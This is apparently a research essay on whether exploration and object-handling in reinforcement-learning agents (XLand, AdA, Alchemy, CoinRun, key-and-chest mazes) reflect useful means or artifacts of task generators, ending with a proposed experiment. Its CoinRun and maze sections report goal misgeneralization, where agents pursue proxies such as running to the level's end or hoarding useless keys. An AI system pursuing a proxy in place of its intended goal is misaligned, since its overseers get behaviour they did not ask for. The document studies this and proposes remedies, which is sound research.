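The difference is more visible when there are many things to try. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and there are more unknown buttons than the agent could press, each independently good with the same probability. The same threshold applies before every new attempt, with $T$ one step smaller each time. If one button in ten is good, the best policy is to try up to eleven buttons and, if they all fail, settle for the safe one. If one in twenty-five is good, the best policy is never to try any. An observer would see one agent trying unknown buttons and another not trying any, although both have the same goal and are acting as well as they can.

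Discounting has the same effect as shortening the episode. DeepMind used a discount factor of 0.99 in XLand, so all future rewards together count for at most 100 steps of undiscounted reward, and the threshold stays at about 1 per cent or above however long the episode lasts.

When a program generates the tasks, it sets how often an untried action works and how much time the agent has left to benefit from it. It therefore also determines whether the best policy looks curious.

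### What training on many tasks converges to

A trained agent isn't told what $p$ is, but it could still learn to act on the right threshold by playing the game thousands of times. Meta-reinforcement learning relies on this. It trains one agent on many tasks so that the agent learns to adapt within a new one. In the version relevant here, the agent isn't told which task it is facing, and its memory lasts for the whole task and is reset before the next.

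Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work out what such training optimises. For an agent that collects rewards $r_t$, the quantity is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,\theta\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ labels the task and $P(\theta)$ is how often the generator produces it. The policy $\pi$ chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen since the task began.

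The agent never sees $\theta$, so it can only do well on average over the tasks that fit what it has seen so far. Among all the training episodes that begin the same way, for example with an unknown button that gave no reward, each task occurs with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after that beginning. Training on these episodes therefore pushes the agent towards the action that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would choose, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. A policy that always makes this choice is called Bayes-optimal, and no other policy gets more reward on average from the same mix of tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe this policy as "tailored specifically to the given task distribution".

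Ortega and colleagues' simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. If all biases are equally common, the ideal forecast of heads after $n$ tosses, $h$ of them heads, is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so one head raises the forecast from one half to two thirds. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 runs of ten tosses, and its memory states formed much the same pattern as a running count of heads and tails. The ideal forecast would be different with a different supply of coins. If half the coins landed heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, a single head should raise the forecast to 82 per cent.

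Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for the ideal solution to be known. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payouts and has to decide when to stop comparing them. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The team trained ten networks on each task and compared the finished agents with the Bayes-optimal one over 500 episodes. In the bandit tasks, the trained agents earned almost the same reward as the Bayes-optimal agent. The ten networks behaved differently from one another early in training, but by the end they all behaved in nearly the same way.

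The team also tested whether the trained networks reached these results in the same way as the Bayes-optimal agent. They looked for a mapping that would translate one agent's memory into the other's and still produce the right outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent could simulate the trained network very well, but the reverse did not always work. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same forecast, but a network may store them as different states.

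For small bandits, then, an agent's task distribution determines how much it explores. This is compatible with exploration being a useful means, since the agent explores where doing so increases its reward. But the agreement with theory doesn't extend to situations that never arose in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. An agent trained where one button in ten is good will assume the same of new buttons until experience within the task corrects it. It won't become more careful or explore more just because the buttons are unfamiliar.

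### When agents learn not to explore

The theory describes where training ends if all goes well. Several experiments show what has to be in place for exploration to appear.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise reward, with no bonus for trying new things. They proposed that exploration would still emerge if the environment has recurring regularities, the agent can remember what happened, and training credits actions for rewards that come much later. In bandits and simple grid worlds, the agents did look for information, but removing either the recurring structure or the memory eliminated this exploration. In the button example, exploring would likewise be useless if the button's quality changed at random on every step, because one press would reveal nothing about the next. An agent without memory couldn't use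 what it learned from a press to choose the better button.

A task distribution can meet these conditions and still teach an agent not to explore. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) varied the diversity of the tasks, the time needed to learn the right strategy for a task, and the length of the agent's "lifetime" in each task. Small changes in these quantities could abruptly switch the best strategy from learning to not learning, and trained networks reproduced the switch. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), which reviews this work, gives two reasons for not learning. If the tasks hardly vary, an uncertain option is very unlikely to be the better one. If the option's payouts are very noisy, one press is no longer enough to tell whether it is better, and the agent's lifetime is too short for the many presses it would need to find out.

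How much an agent explores can be very specific to the family of tasks. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a meta-trained agent facing bandits whose options depend on one another. After a single exploratory action that brought no reward, the agent stopped exploring, which was the best strategy for that family.

Agents can also fail to explore when exploring would help. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that leading methods get stuck when an agent has to give up reward early to earn more later. The button example suggests how this can happen. Suppose $p$ is 20 per cent and nine steps remain. An agent that tries the unknown button and then keeps the better one gains 0.5 on average. But an agent that has not yet learned to keep a good button, and always goes back to the safe one, loses 0.3 on average by trying the unknown button.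 Training may therefore eliminate exploration before the agent has learned to use what it finds. Norman's remedy is to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

This is a difficulty for the useful-means view. The two halves of the strategy are useful together, but one does harm without the other, so a learner that improves by small steps may never acquire both.

### AdA: an agent with several attempts at each task

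DeepMind made trying things out the central skill in its next version of XLand. The 2023 paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), a large network trained by meta-reinforcement learning.

The new version of XLand added production rules, which let objects turn into other objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The generator could hide from the agent a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it. Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and a training episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory.

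AdA also had information that the 2021 agents lacked. On each step, it received its previous action and reward, along with the camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, and the time and trial information. Seeing its reward lets an agent tell directly whether the last thing it tried worked.

This arrangement makes exploration very attractive, because anything the agent discovers in the first trial remains useful in all the others, and any mess it makes lasts only until the next reset. The button example shows the effect roughly if each trial is treated as one step. With a single trial, the unknown button is worth pressing only if it is more likely to be good than bad. With six trials, the required probability that it is good drops to about 14 per cent, and with 24 it drops to 4 per cent.

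The generator also made sure that each single-player task had a solution. It first sampled a goal, then built a chain of one to four rules that the agent had to trigger in sequence to produce the objects in the goal. The world began with the objects for the first rule and up to ten distractors. The generator then added dead-end rules, which used up distractors or needed objects and produced only more distractors, so one wrong combination could make the goal unreachable for the rest of the trial. According to the paper, the dead ends discourage agents from triggering every rule indiscriminately. DeepMind therefore tuned the consequences of a mistake as well as the chance of success.

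AdA learned to make use of extra trials. When it had more of them, its score in the last trial improved on over 80 per cent of 1,000 test tasks from the same generator. On 30 probe tasks, which the team wrote by hand and kept out of training, its median score rose with the number of trials about as fast as that of human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one probe task, the goal is to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and either found the solution or destroyed the objects it needed. With more trials, it collected the right objects and combined them faster, and after eight trials it did nearly as well as a version of AdA that had trained on the probe tasks themselves.

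Neither AdA nor the smaller agent it imitated for its first four billion steps was trained with self reward-play. An agent can evidently start trying combinations without being rewarded for the trying itself.

The task generator is harder to rule out. The paper compares training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) with training on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents of the same size scored higher after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks they found hardest, and the larger network gained more. The paper also varied the complexity of the tasks while keeping their number the same, for example by making the ground flat or uneven. It found that simple environments can limit how much a larger network helps, though each group of agents was tested on its own kind of task.

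These results are consistent with both views. If useful means recur across goals, a larger and richer set of goals should teach more general methods. Such a set should also give better coverage of test tasks that came from the same program. Neither comparison varied how often an untried combination works or how large the penalty is for a wrong one, the two quantities that set the threshold.

A further comparison changed the number of training trials, so it does bear on the threshold. Agents that trained with at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials at test time. Agents that trained with up to 24 did much better in later trials, particularly when they also had a longer memory. A longer memory without the extra training trials brought no improvement. DeepMind suggests that longer episodes let the agent learn better ways to explore and to refine what it finds. The scores don't separate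 these two skills, but the episode length set by the generator clearly affected how long the agent kept improving.

AdA failed on a probe task called Spacer Tool, which human players could solve. The task requires using one object to move another, a situation that the paper reports is extremely rare in XLand. Moving one thing with another is useful for many goals, so the failure suggests that a behavior's general usefulness is not enough for an agent to learn it without practice. However, this is only one task, and AdA may also have failed for other reasons.

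### Alchemy: agents that tried things and learned little

AdA's production rules were inspired by *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), an earlier DeepMind benchmark on which agents had done badly. The player dips stones into potions to change their size, colour or shape, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A marker on each stone shows its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Each trial offers three stones and twelve potions, and an episode has ten trials.

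The effects of the potions stay the same for a whole episode and change in the next one. There are 167,424 possible sets of effects, or "chemistries", but some principles hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has seen what red does also knows what green does. A good player would experiment early, work out the chemistry and use fewer potions later.

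Because the team wrote the generator, they could build an ideal observer to compare with the agents. It tracks every chemistry that fits its observations so far and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward by the end of the trial. They also built an oracle that is given the chemistry from the start, and a random heuristic that dips a stone into one potion after another until the stone is worth 15 points. The agents, IMPALA and VMPO, were two strong reinforcement learning systems of the time, each trained for 20 billion steps. VMPO also trained on a symbolic version of the game, which has no 3D world to see or walk through.

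| Player | Average points per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

An agent could gain far more points by discovering the chemistry in this game than it lost in the process. The ideal observer had to discover it, yet scored only about 4 points less than the oracle and almost 139 points more than the random heuristic. VMPO achieved less than a tenth of that 139-point gain, and IMPALA achieved none of it.

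VMPO used more potions in the first trial than the ideal observer, and by the end of the episode its actions had revealed the chemistry to anyone keeping track. But it used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. Wang and colleagues also compared its choices with those of two artificial players, one that used the opposite pairs and one that ignored them, and found that VMPO more closely matched the one that ignored them. It was in effect dipping stones at random until one became valuable, which could easily look like curiosity to someone watching.

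Neither of the two views predicts this failure. Learning the chemistry was extremely useful and earned reward in every episode the generator produced. The structure recurred, the agents had memory, and ten trials gave them plenty of time to benefit from what they learned. The Bayes-optimal policy for this task distribution would have explored and then used what it found, but training didn't produce that policy. This is consistent with Mikulik and colleagues' result, which holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

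To close the gap, the team gave the agent a running list of the chemistries that were still possible in the symbolic game. Its score rose sharply, and it began to use fewer potions in later trials. The agent also came close to the ideal observer's score without extra information at test time when the team added a side task during training, in which the network had to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present and which chemistry was in force. The side task left the game's rewards unchanged, but the agent had learned to represent the game in a way that let it use the results of its attempts.

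AdA evidently got past this obstacle, since its scores improved from trial to trial. The AdA paper's ablations suggest that the agent's memory and curriculum were responsible. A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these worlds, and training on uniformly sampled tasks did much worse than training on tasks selected to suit the agent's current ability. But AdA's scores don't show how close its exploration came to the best possible, because XLand has no ideal observer and the scores are relative to a version of AdA with extra training.

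### Exploration from the learning algorithm itself

If the learner's design can prevent useful exploration, it might also produce exploration that neither rewards nor a variety of tasks would explain. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) studies such a case: Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning, an algorithm that gives the agent a single state to reach and no reward. Agents trained this way nevertheless search mazes and learn to manipulate objects before they have ever reached the goal.

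The algorithm represents each state $s$ by a vector $\psi(s)$ of fixed length. It adjusts the vectors so that an action taken in one state matches the states that tend to follow it and not unrelated ones. The agent then prefers actions whose consequences match the vector of the goal, $\psi(g)$. Under an assumption about how well the training aligns these vectors, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the agent in effect maximises

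$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\Big].$$

So although nobody supplies a reward, the agent behaves as if states earned reward for resembling the goal in its own representation.

At the start of training, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. As the agent moves around, the algorithm has to learn which states follow which. A component that all the vectors share doesn't help with this, and because the vectors have a fixed length, it takes up room that could be used to tell states apart. Training therefore removes it from the vectors of states the agent has visited. Those states then resemble the goal less, so the agent is no longer drawn to places where it has been without success but is still drawn to unvisited ones. Once the agent finds the goal, the states on the way there start to match it, and the agent follows the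 same route again.

To check whether this depended on a neural network, the team built a version without one. It stored each state's vector in a lookup table and assumed that the agent knew where each move would lead. The agent still explored effectively on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. Before it found the goal, the states it had visited most often had the vectors least similar to the goal's. After it found the goal, those states had the most similar vectors.

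The team then replaced the vectors with a separate number for every pair of states. With three discs the puzzle has 27 states, which makes 729 independent numbers. With the same training objective, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration comes from low-rank representations, in which short vectors determine all the similarities between states, so the similarities can't vary independently.

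They also changed the vectors directly. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even in runs where it later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it.

The agent has only one goal here, so its exploration can't reflect a range of tasks. The exploration does help the agent reach that goal, and the team notes that it resembles older methods that treat every unexplored state as promising until proved otherwise. But the detours show that the agent follows a similarity score even where this is useless. An observer who saw only the successful searches could easily mistake them for reasoning about the value of information.

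The mechanism may not carry over to XLand. In these mazes, exploration develops during training as the vectors change. AdA tries different combinations within a few minutes, while its weights stay fixed, so whatever drives its exploration must work through memory. Bastankhah and colleagues also limit their claims to tasks of reaching a goal, and leave open how well the method would work with rewards in general. Their study does show that the learning rule can cause exploratory behaviour, and that a list of goals or tasks would not reveal this cause.

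### Cheap information and a long future

The claim that trying things out serves most goals is still correct within limits, and the button example can locate them. If the safe button pays $s$ instead of 0.5, trying the unknown one is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{s}{s+(1-s)T}.$$

With nine steps left and a safe reward of 0.1, a chance of success of just over 1 per cent is enough to make exploring worthwhile. With a safe reward of 0.9, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. If the safe button gives no reward, any chance of success is enough, whatever the goal and however few steps remain.

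DeepMind's 2021 agents were probably close to that last case when they kept reshuffling cubes with no apparent plan. For such an agent, trying whatever is within reach is a convergent means, as long as an attempt has some chance of working and a failed one wastes only time. XLand mostly met both conditions because of its filter and its forgiving worlds.

Exploration is less often worthwhile when mistakes are permanent. Suppose the safe button again gives a reward of 0.5, but pressing a bad unknown button ends the game. The agent would then lose all its future rewards, so trying the unknown button is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 50 per cent, however long the game could last. For most goals, an agent that has a decent fallback and can't undo an error will do better by leaving unfamiliar things alone.

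## What happens when the training tasks are changed

Suppose two agents take the same test with the same goal and differ only in their training tasks. If agents handle objects because it helps with the current goal, both should do so about equally often, as long as both know how. If the habit comes from the task generator, they should handle objects at different rates. XLand's ablations don't show which prediction is right because they measured scores, not behaviour. But researchers have made this kind of comparison in much simpler games by changing the training levels and keeping the test levels fixed.

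### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which a program generates the levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right. The obstacles in between kill the agent on contact. The program can generate any number of levels, but in all of them the agent reaches the coin by going right.

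Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

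The team then trained a series of agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin's position was random. With a share of 2 per cent, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. A 2 per cent share gives agents only a weak incentive to look for the coin. The coin is at the end of the other 98 per cent of levels, so an agent that always runs there loses at most 2 per cent of the reward available in training. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for agents to learn what the reward depends on, rather than simply repeat what most of their training tasks rewarded.

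The exceptions don't have to cover every position in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication that spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level. Agents trained this way also collected coins anywhere else in the level. A maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the top right-hand corner of the maze and gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

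All the CoinRun agents faced the same kind of test levels and got the same reward for the coin, so the differences in their behaviour must come from the training levels, as the rival view predicts. However, CoinRun has only one goal, so running right was never a means to many goals. The results show that an accident of the level generator can produce a lasting habit, but not whether lifting objects in XLand is such a habit.

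Even someone who knows about the accident in the training levels can't predict exactly which habit it will produce. The agents' networks had one output that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It ran through all 114 times it got there, although its estimate of future reward had typically peaked just before the wall. Training on the same levels had led one output to associate the wall with reward and the other to keep choosing to run right.

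### More keys than chests

A second game from the same paper is closer to XLand because the agent has to collect objects for later use. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent picks up a key by walking into it and uses up one key for each chest it opens. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

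A key is a true means here because no chest opens without one, and any other goal that required an open chest would also require a key. The useful-means view therefore explains well why the agents learned to collect keys although nobody rewarded them for it.

The number of keys worth collecting depends on the level generator. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests. Every key is useful in a level with five keys and ten chests, but in a level with ten keys and five chests, an agent can use only five keys, and fetching the rest wastes time. Every training level had more chests than keys, so the agents had no opportunity to learn the difference between collecting every key and collecting only the useful ones.

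The result therefore fits both views. The agents collected keys because keys were useful, and didn't stop because keys had been scarce in training. Langosco and colleagues add that picking up keys may have been easier to learn as a goal because it happened more often than opening chests and was also correlated with success in training.

An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped once it had enough. The surplus keys had no use, but the agents had learned to collect keys in levels where they were useful. An observer who saw the agents only in those training levels could not have told whether they were collecting keys to open chests or out of habit. The same problem arises when an XLand agent lifts a cube that its goal requires it to move.

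The habit also carried only a small penalty. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour to fetch a useless key reduced the value of later rewards by only 2 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent in XLand. A habit that persists in this game might therefore disappear in XLand, at least in tasks where the agent already knows how to reach its goal.

### How rare the exceptions can be

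The 2 per cent result in CoinRun raises the question of how few exceptions are enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this with theory and experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the true goal, which earns the reward, with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. In CoinRun, a level with the coin halfway along would normally be distinguishing, since an agent can jump over the coin on its way to the end.

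Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that an agent's total in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels. If $\bar G$ is its average loss in the distinguishing ones, its average loss over the whole of training is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\,\bar G\le\alpha.$$

Training never finds a perfect policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ it can stop at one that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem proves only that this can happen. Whether it happens depends on which policies the network learns easily.

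The team built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. They varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. All agents played distinguishing levels in the final test. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, began to produce the intended behaviour.

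| Game | What earns reward | What agents pursue instead | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | The top left-hand corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | The dish it usually lies on | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

The dish may need fewer exceptions than the corner because collecting the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes for an empty dish gets nothing. An agent that reaches an empty corner can keep moving and may still find the cheese.

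Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured behaviour as well as score, recording how many keys the mouse carried on average in levels with at most three chests to open. The training mixes that led to low rewards also led agents to carry more keys. Agents that had hardly ever encountered plentiful keys in training carried many more surplus keys than agents that had encountered them often enough.

This is the best evidence here for the rival view. In the test levels, a fourth key was useless to every agent, whatever its training. If the agents had handled keys only when it helped with the current task, the training mix should have made little difference.

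Agents also did not do well in the reverse case, when they trained only on levels with plentiful keys and then faced levels with scarce keys and plentiful chests. They may have lacked practice at visiting many chests, or at going back for more keys. Either way, they didn't learn a method that worked in both kinds of level, even though keys are just as necessary in both.

The same experiment also counts against a crude version of the rival view. With $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, nine training levels in ten still favoured taking every key, yet the agents learned to collect fewer when chests were scarce, as one would expect of agents that use keys as means. Whether training produces a habit or something more like a choice of means therefore seems to depend partly on how often it includes cases where the habit doesn't help.

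For XLand, we would need to know the share of accepted tasks in which holding an object was useless. If it was well above 10 per cent, ordinary training might have taught the agents to hold objects only when it helped. But the thresholds in these mazes differ tenfold between games, so we can't use them to estimate XLand's threshold reliably.

The total number of exceptions may matter as well as their share. In the dish game, ordinary training normally lasted 200 million steps. At a share of 0.1 per cent, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond that. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the team's alternative methods achieved in 200 million. However, these agents may have met too few exceptions, since 1.5 billion steps at a share of 0.01 per cent include only about 150,000 steps in distinguishing levels, fewer than the roughly 200,000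 in a 200-million-step run at 0.1 per cent.

### Choosing which tasks to repeat

Those alternative methods leave the original mix of levels alone and change which levels the agent practises. They use regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most that any policy could get there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V$ is its expected discounted reward. The ideal is minimax regret, where the policy's largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum then has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$, however often each level occurs.

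In practice, a program stores the 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seems highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the program keeps any it finds. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, which can turn one rare level into many similar ones.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. ACCEL was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided that it had access to the best possible score for each level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, the method succeeded even when the original mix contained none.

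In a more realistic setting, the program has to estimate the best possible score, using the highest score the agent has achieved so far. This worked badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When a maze has only three chests, an agent is unlikely to reach a high score by chance. The program then underestimates the best possible score, calculates too little regret and drops the levels the agent needs.

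Two agents can train on tasks from the same generator and still behave differently because different rules selected those tasks. XLand's filter selected tasks using the agent's scores rather than its regret. If a habit of picking things up made the agent fail a task completely, the filter would have rejected that task as too hard. A regret-based rule would keep it, as long as the regret estimate reflected that a better score was possible.

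The filter also limited how strongly training could discourage slightly wasteful habits. An agent that could reach its goal in 100 steps but first took 20 steps to pick up an irrelevant cube would still score about 780 out of 900 every time. At its starting thresholds, the filter would discard that task as too easy, so the agent would not practise skipping the cube. The agent could still lose the habit through harder tasks, but the filter weakens the argument that a habit must have been useful to survive XLand's later training.

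### Same tasks, different eyes

On both views, the cause lies in the tasks. But agents trained on identical tasks can also behave differently if they perceive those tasks differently. In the main version of the dish game, the mouse's view of the maze contained six copies of the dish's location and one of the cheese's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed only the number of copies of the dish's location. With a single copy, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. With more copies, the agents became significantly more likely to go for the dish.

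Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training levels gave no reason to prefer either colour or shape, but the agents went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time. Something about the network or the learning algorithm must have made colour easier to learn.

XLand's agents received a signal indicating when they were holding something, which may have made holding easier to learn as an end in itself, much as the extra copies did for the dish. If so, even a complete list of XLand's training tasks would not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

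### Keeping the statistics and removing the rule

In the coin and key experiments, the researchers changed how often certain levels occurred. Another approach is to keep the surface statistics of the tasks the same and remove the rule that produced them. If the agents have learned the rule, they should do worse without it. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) did this with a simple game in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, and also had people play it.

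The player sees a 7-by-7 board of covered tiles with one red tile showing. The aim is to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. In the rule-built boards, a program arranges the red tiles in a chain, a tree or a loop by repeatedly applying a simple rule. A player who recognises a chain, for example, can follow it in a straight line.

To make the control boards, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict the colour of any tile in a rule-built board from the colours of all the others. They then started with randomly coloured boards and used the network's predictions to recolour them one tile at a time, going over each board 20 times. The resulting boards look much like the rule-built ones but don't have to be chains, trees or loops. The team found no significant difference between the two sets in the balance of red and blue, or in how often neighbouring pairs and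 triples of tiles had the same colour.

Fifty people, 25 for each kind of board, played 24 boards each without any training. The agents were recurrent networks that trained for a million episodes on either rule-built or control boards, then played new boards of the same kind.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-built boards than on the control boards, while the agents uncovered more. People also did better than these agents on both kinds of board. The team then gave the agent a convolutional layer, a standard component that makes patterns among neighbouring tiles easier to detect. This version did better than people on the control boards but still did worse on the rule-built ones, so being worse at the game overall doesn't fully explain the agents' trouble with the rule.

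The change in play over the course of a board supports the same conclusion. On rule-built boards, people chose red tiles more reliably in the second half, as if they had worked out the shape and were following it. The original agents improved in the second half only on the control boards. A few control boards happened to fit one of the rules, and people did better on those than on the rest, but the agents did not.

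The agents did reasonably well on new boards built from the rules, and without the control set, this could have looked like evidence that they had learned those rules. The same doubt applies to scores on XLand's test tasks, because those tasks closely resembled the training tasks. An agent could do well on them by learning what usually precedes reward, without treating any step as a means to the goal.

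The study found no significant differences between the two sets in three statistics, but that doesn't prove they were equally difficult in every other way. The people also had a lifetime of experience with lines and loops, and the network was small. Kumar and colleagues say that a different architecture or a much richer training environment might lead agents to learn such rules. Their method is more useful here than their result for one network, because a similar control could be made for holding objects.

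### A proposed experiment

None of these experiments separates three explanations of why an agent picks things up: training rewarded holding itself, training often required carrying, or the agent holds things when doing so helps with its current goal. A new experiment could try to separate them by varying how often training goals reward holding and how often they require carrying, then testing the agents on goals for which holding anything has no benefit and slightly lowers performance.

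The open-source library XLand-MiniGrid (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) has most of what this experiment requires. It is a much simpler version of XLand, set on a grid, and the team built it partly because DeepMind's version isn't public. The agent can move, turn, pick up one object at a time and put it down. The library's goals include holding an object, standing next to one, and having two objects next to each other. Users can write their own tasks or generate them with a script. They would have to change the source code only to add new types of goal, which this experiment doesn't need.

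The design would use four groups of agents. The first would train only on walking goals, such as standing next to a yellow ball. The second would train on 99 per cent holding goals, which reward holding an object, and 1 per cent walking goals. The third would have carrying goals, such as getting a pyramid next to a square, in place of the holding goals. The fourth would have holding and carrying goals in equal numbers, again with 1 per cent walking goals. Agents in the last three groups would have to pick something up about equally often, but for different reasons, which gives the design a rough version of Kumar and colleagues' control.

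All four groups would take the test on walking goals with combinations of objects and positions they had not seen. The test would measure how often an agent picks up an object it doesn't need.

| Goals in training | If direct reward explains holding | If the need to carry explains holding | If agents hold things only when it helps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Mostly holding | Common | Rare | Rare |
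| Mostly carrying | Rare | Common | Rare |
| Mostly holding and carrying | Common | Common | Rare |

The group that trained mostly on carrying goals would be the most informative. If its agents picked up useless objects, direct reward could not explain this, because they were never rewarded for holding. As with the surplus keys, a useful step would have become a habit that continued when it was no longer useful. Its usefulness in training could explain how the agents acquired the habit, but not why they picked up useless objects in the test.

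Finding few unneeded pick-ups in every group would support the useful-means view only if the agents could pick up objects when a goal required it. An agent that never learned to pick anything up would also make no unneeded pick-ups. A second test with carrying goals would check for this skill in the groups that had practised carrying.

The 1 per cent of walking goals penalise unnecessary holding, as the distinguishing levels do in the maze games, so their share should also vary, perhaps from 10 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. If it is too large, all the groups may learn to leave useless objects alone, and the experiment will show no difference between them. If walking goals are left out altogether, agents might pick things up in the test simply because they don't understand what to do. When Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on three types of goal and tested them on the other types, the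 agents performed much worse on the unfamiliar ones.

For the same reason, the agents must be able to see their goal. The library's main experiments hide it, and an agent that doesn't know what will bring reward has a good reason to try picking things up. The team also ran a preliminary experiment with visible goals and rules. The agent learned to solve simple new tasks, though not optimally, and mostly failed at the hardest ones. The proposed experiment should therefore use only the simplest tasks, in which no object turns into another. Useless objects should also lie away from the shortest route, because picking one up might otherwise be the quickest way past it.

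Holding an object can reduce an agent's reward by wasting time. Picking the object up and putting it down again takes two steps, which lowers the later reward by about 2 per cent with the discount factor of 0.99 that the library's example agents use. A larger penalty might need extra code, because the library can't combine goals into something like "stand next to the ball while holding nothing".

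The experiment would need a modest amount of computing time. Nikulin and colleagues report that training for 10 billion steps took three to five hours on a single graphics processor. There would be ten conditions, with three groups each trained on three different shares of walking goals, plus the group that trains only on walking. Five runs of each would take 150 to 250 graphics-processor hours in total.

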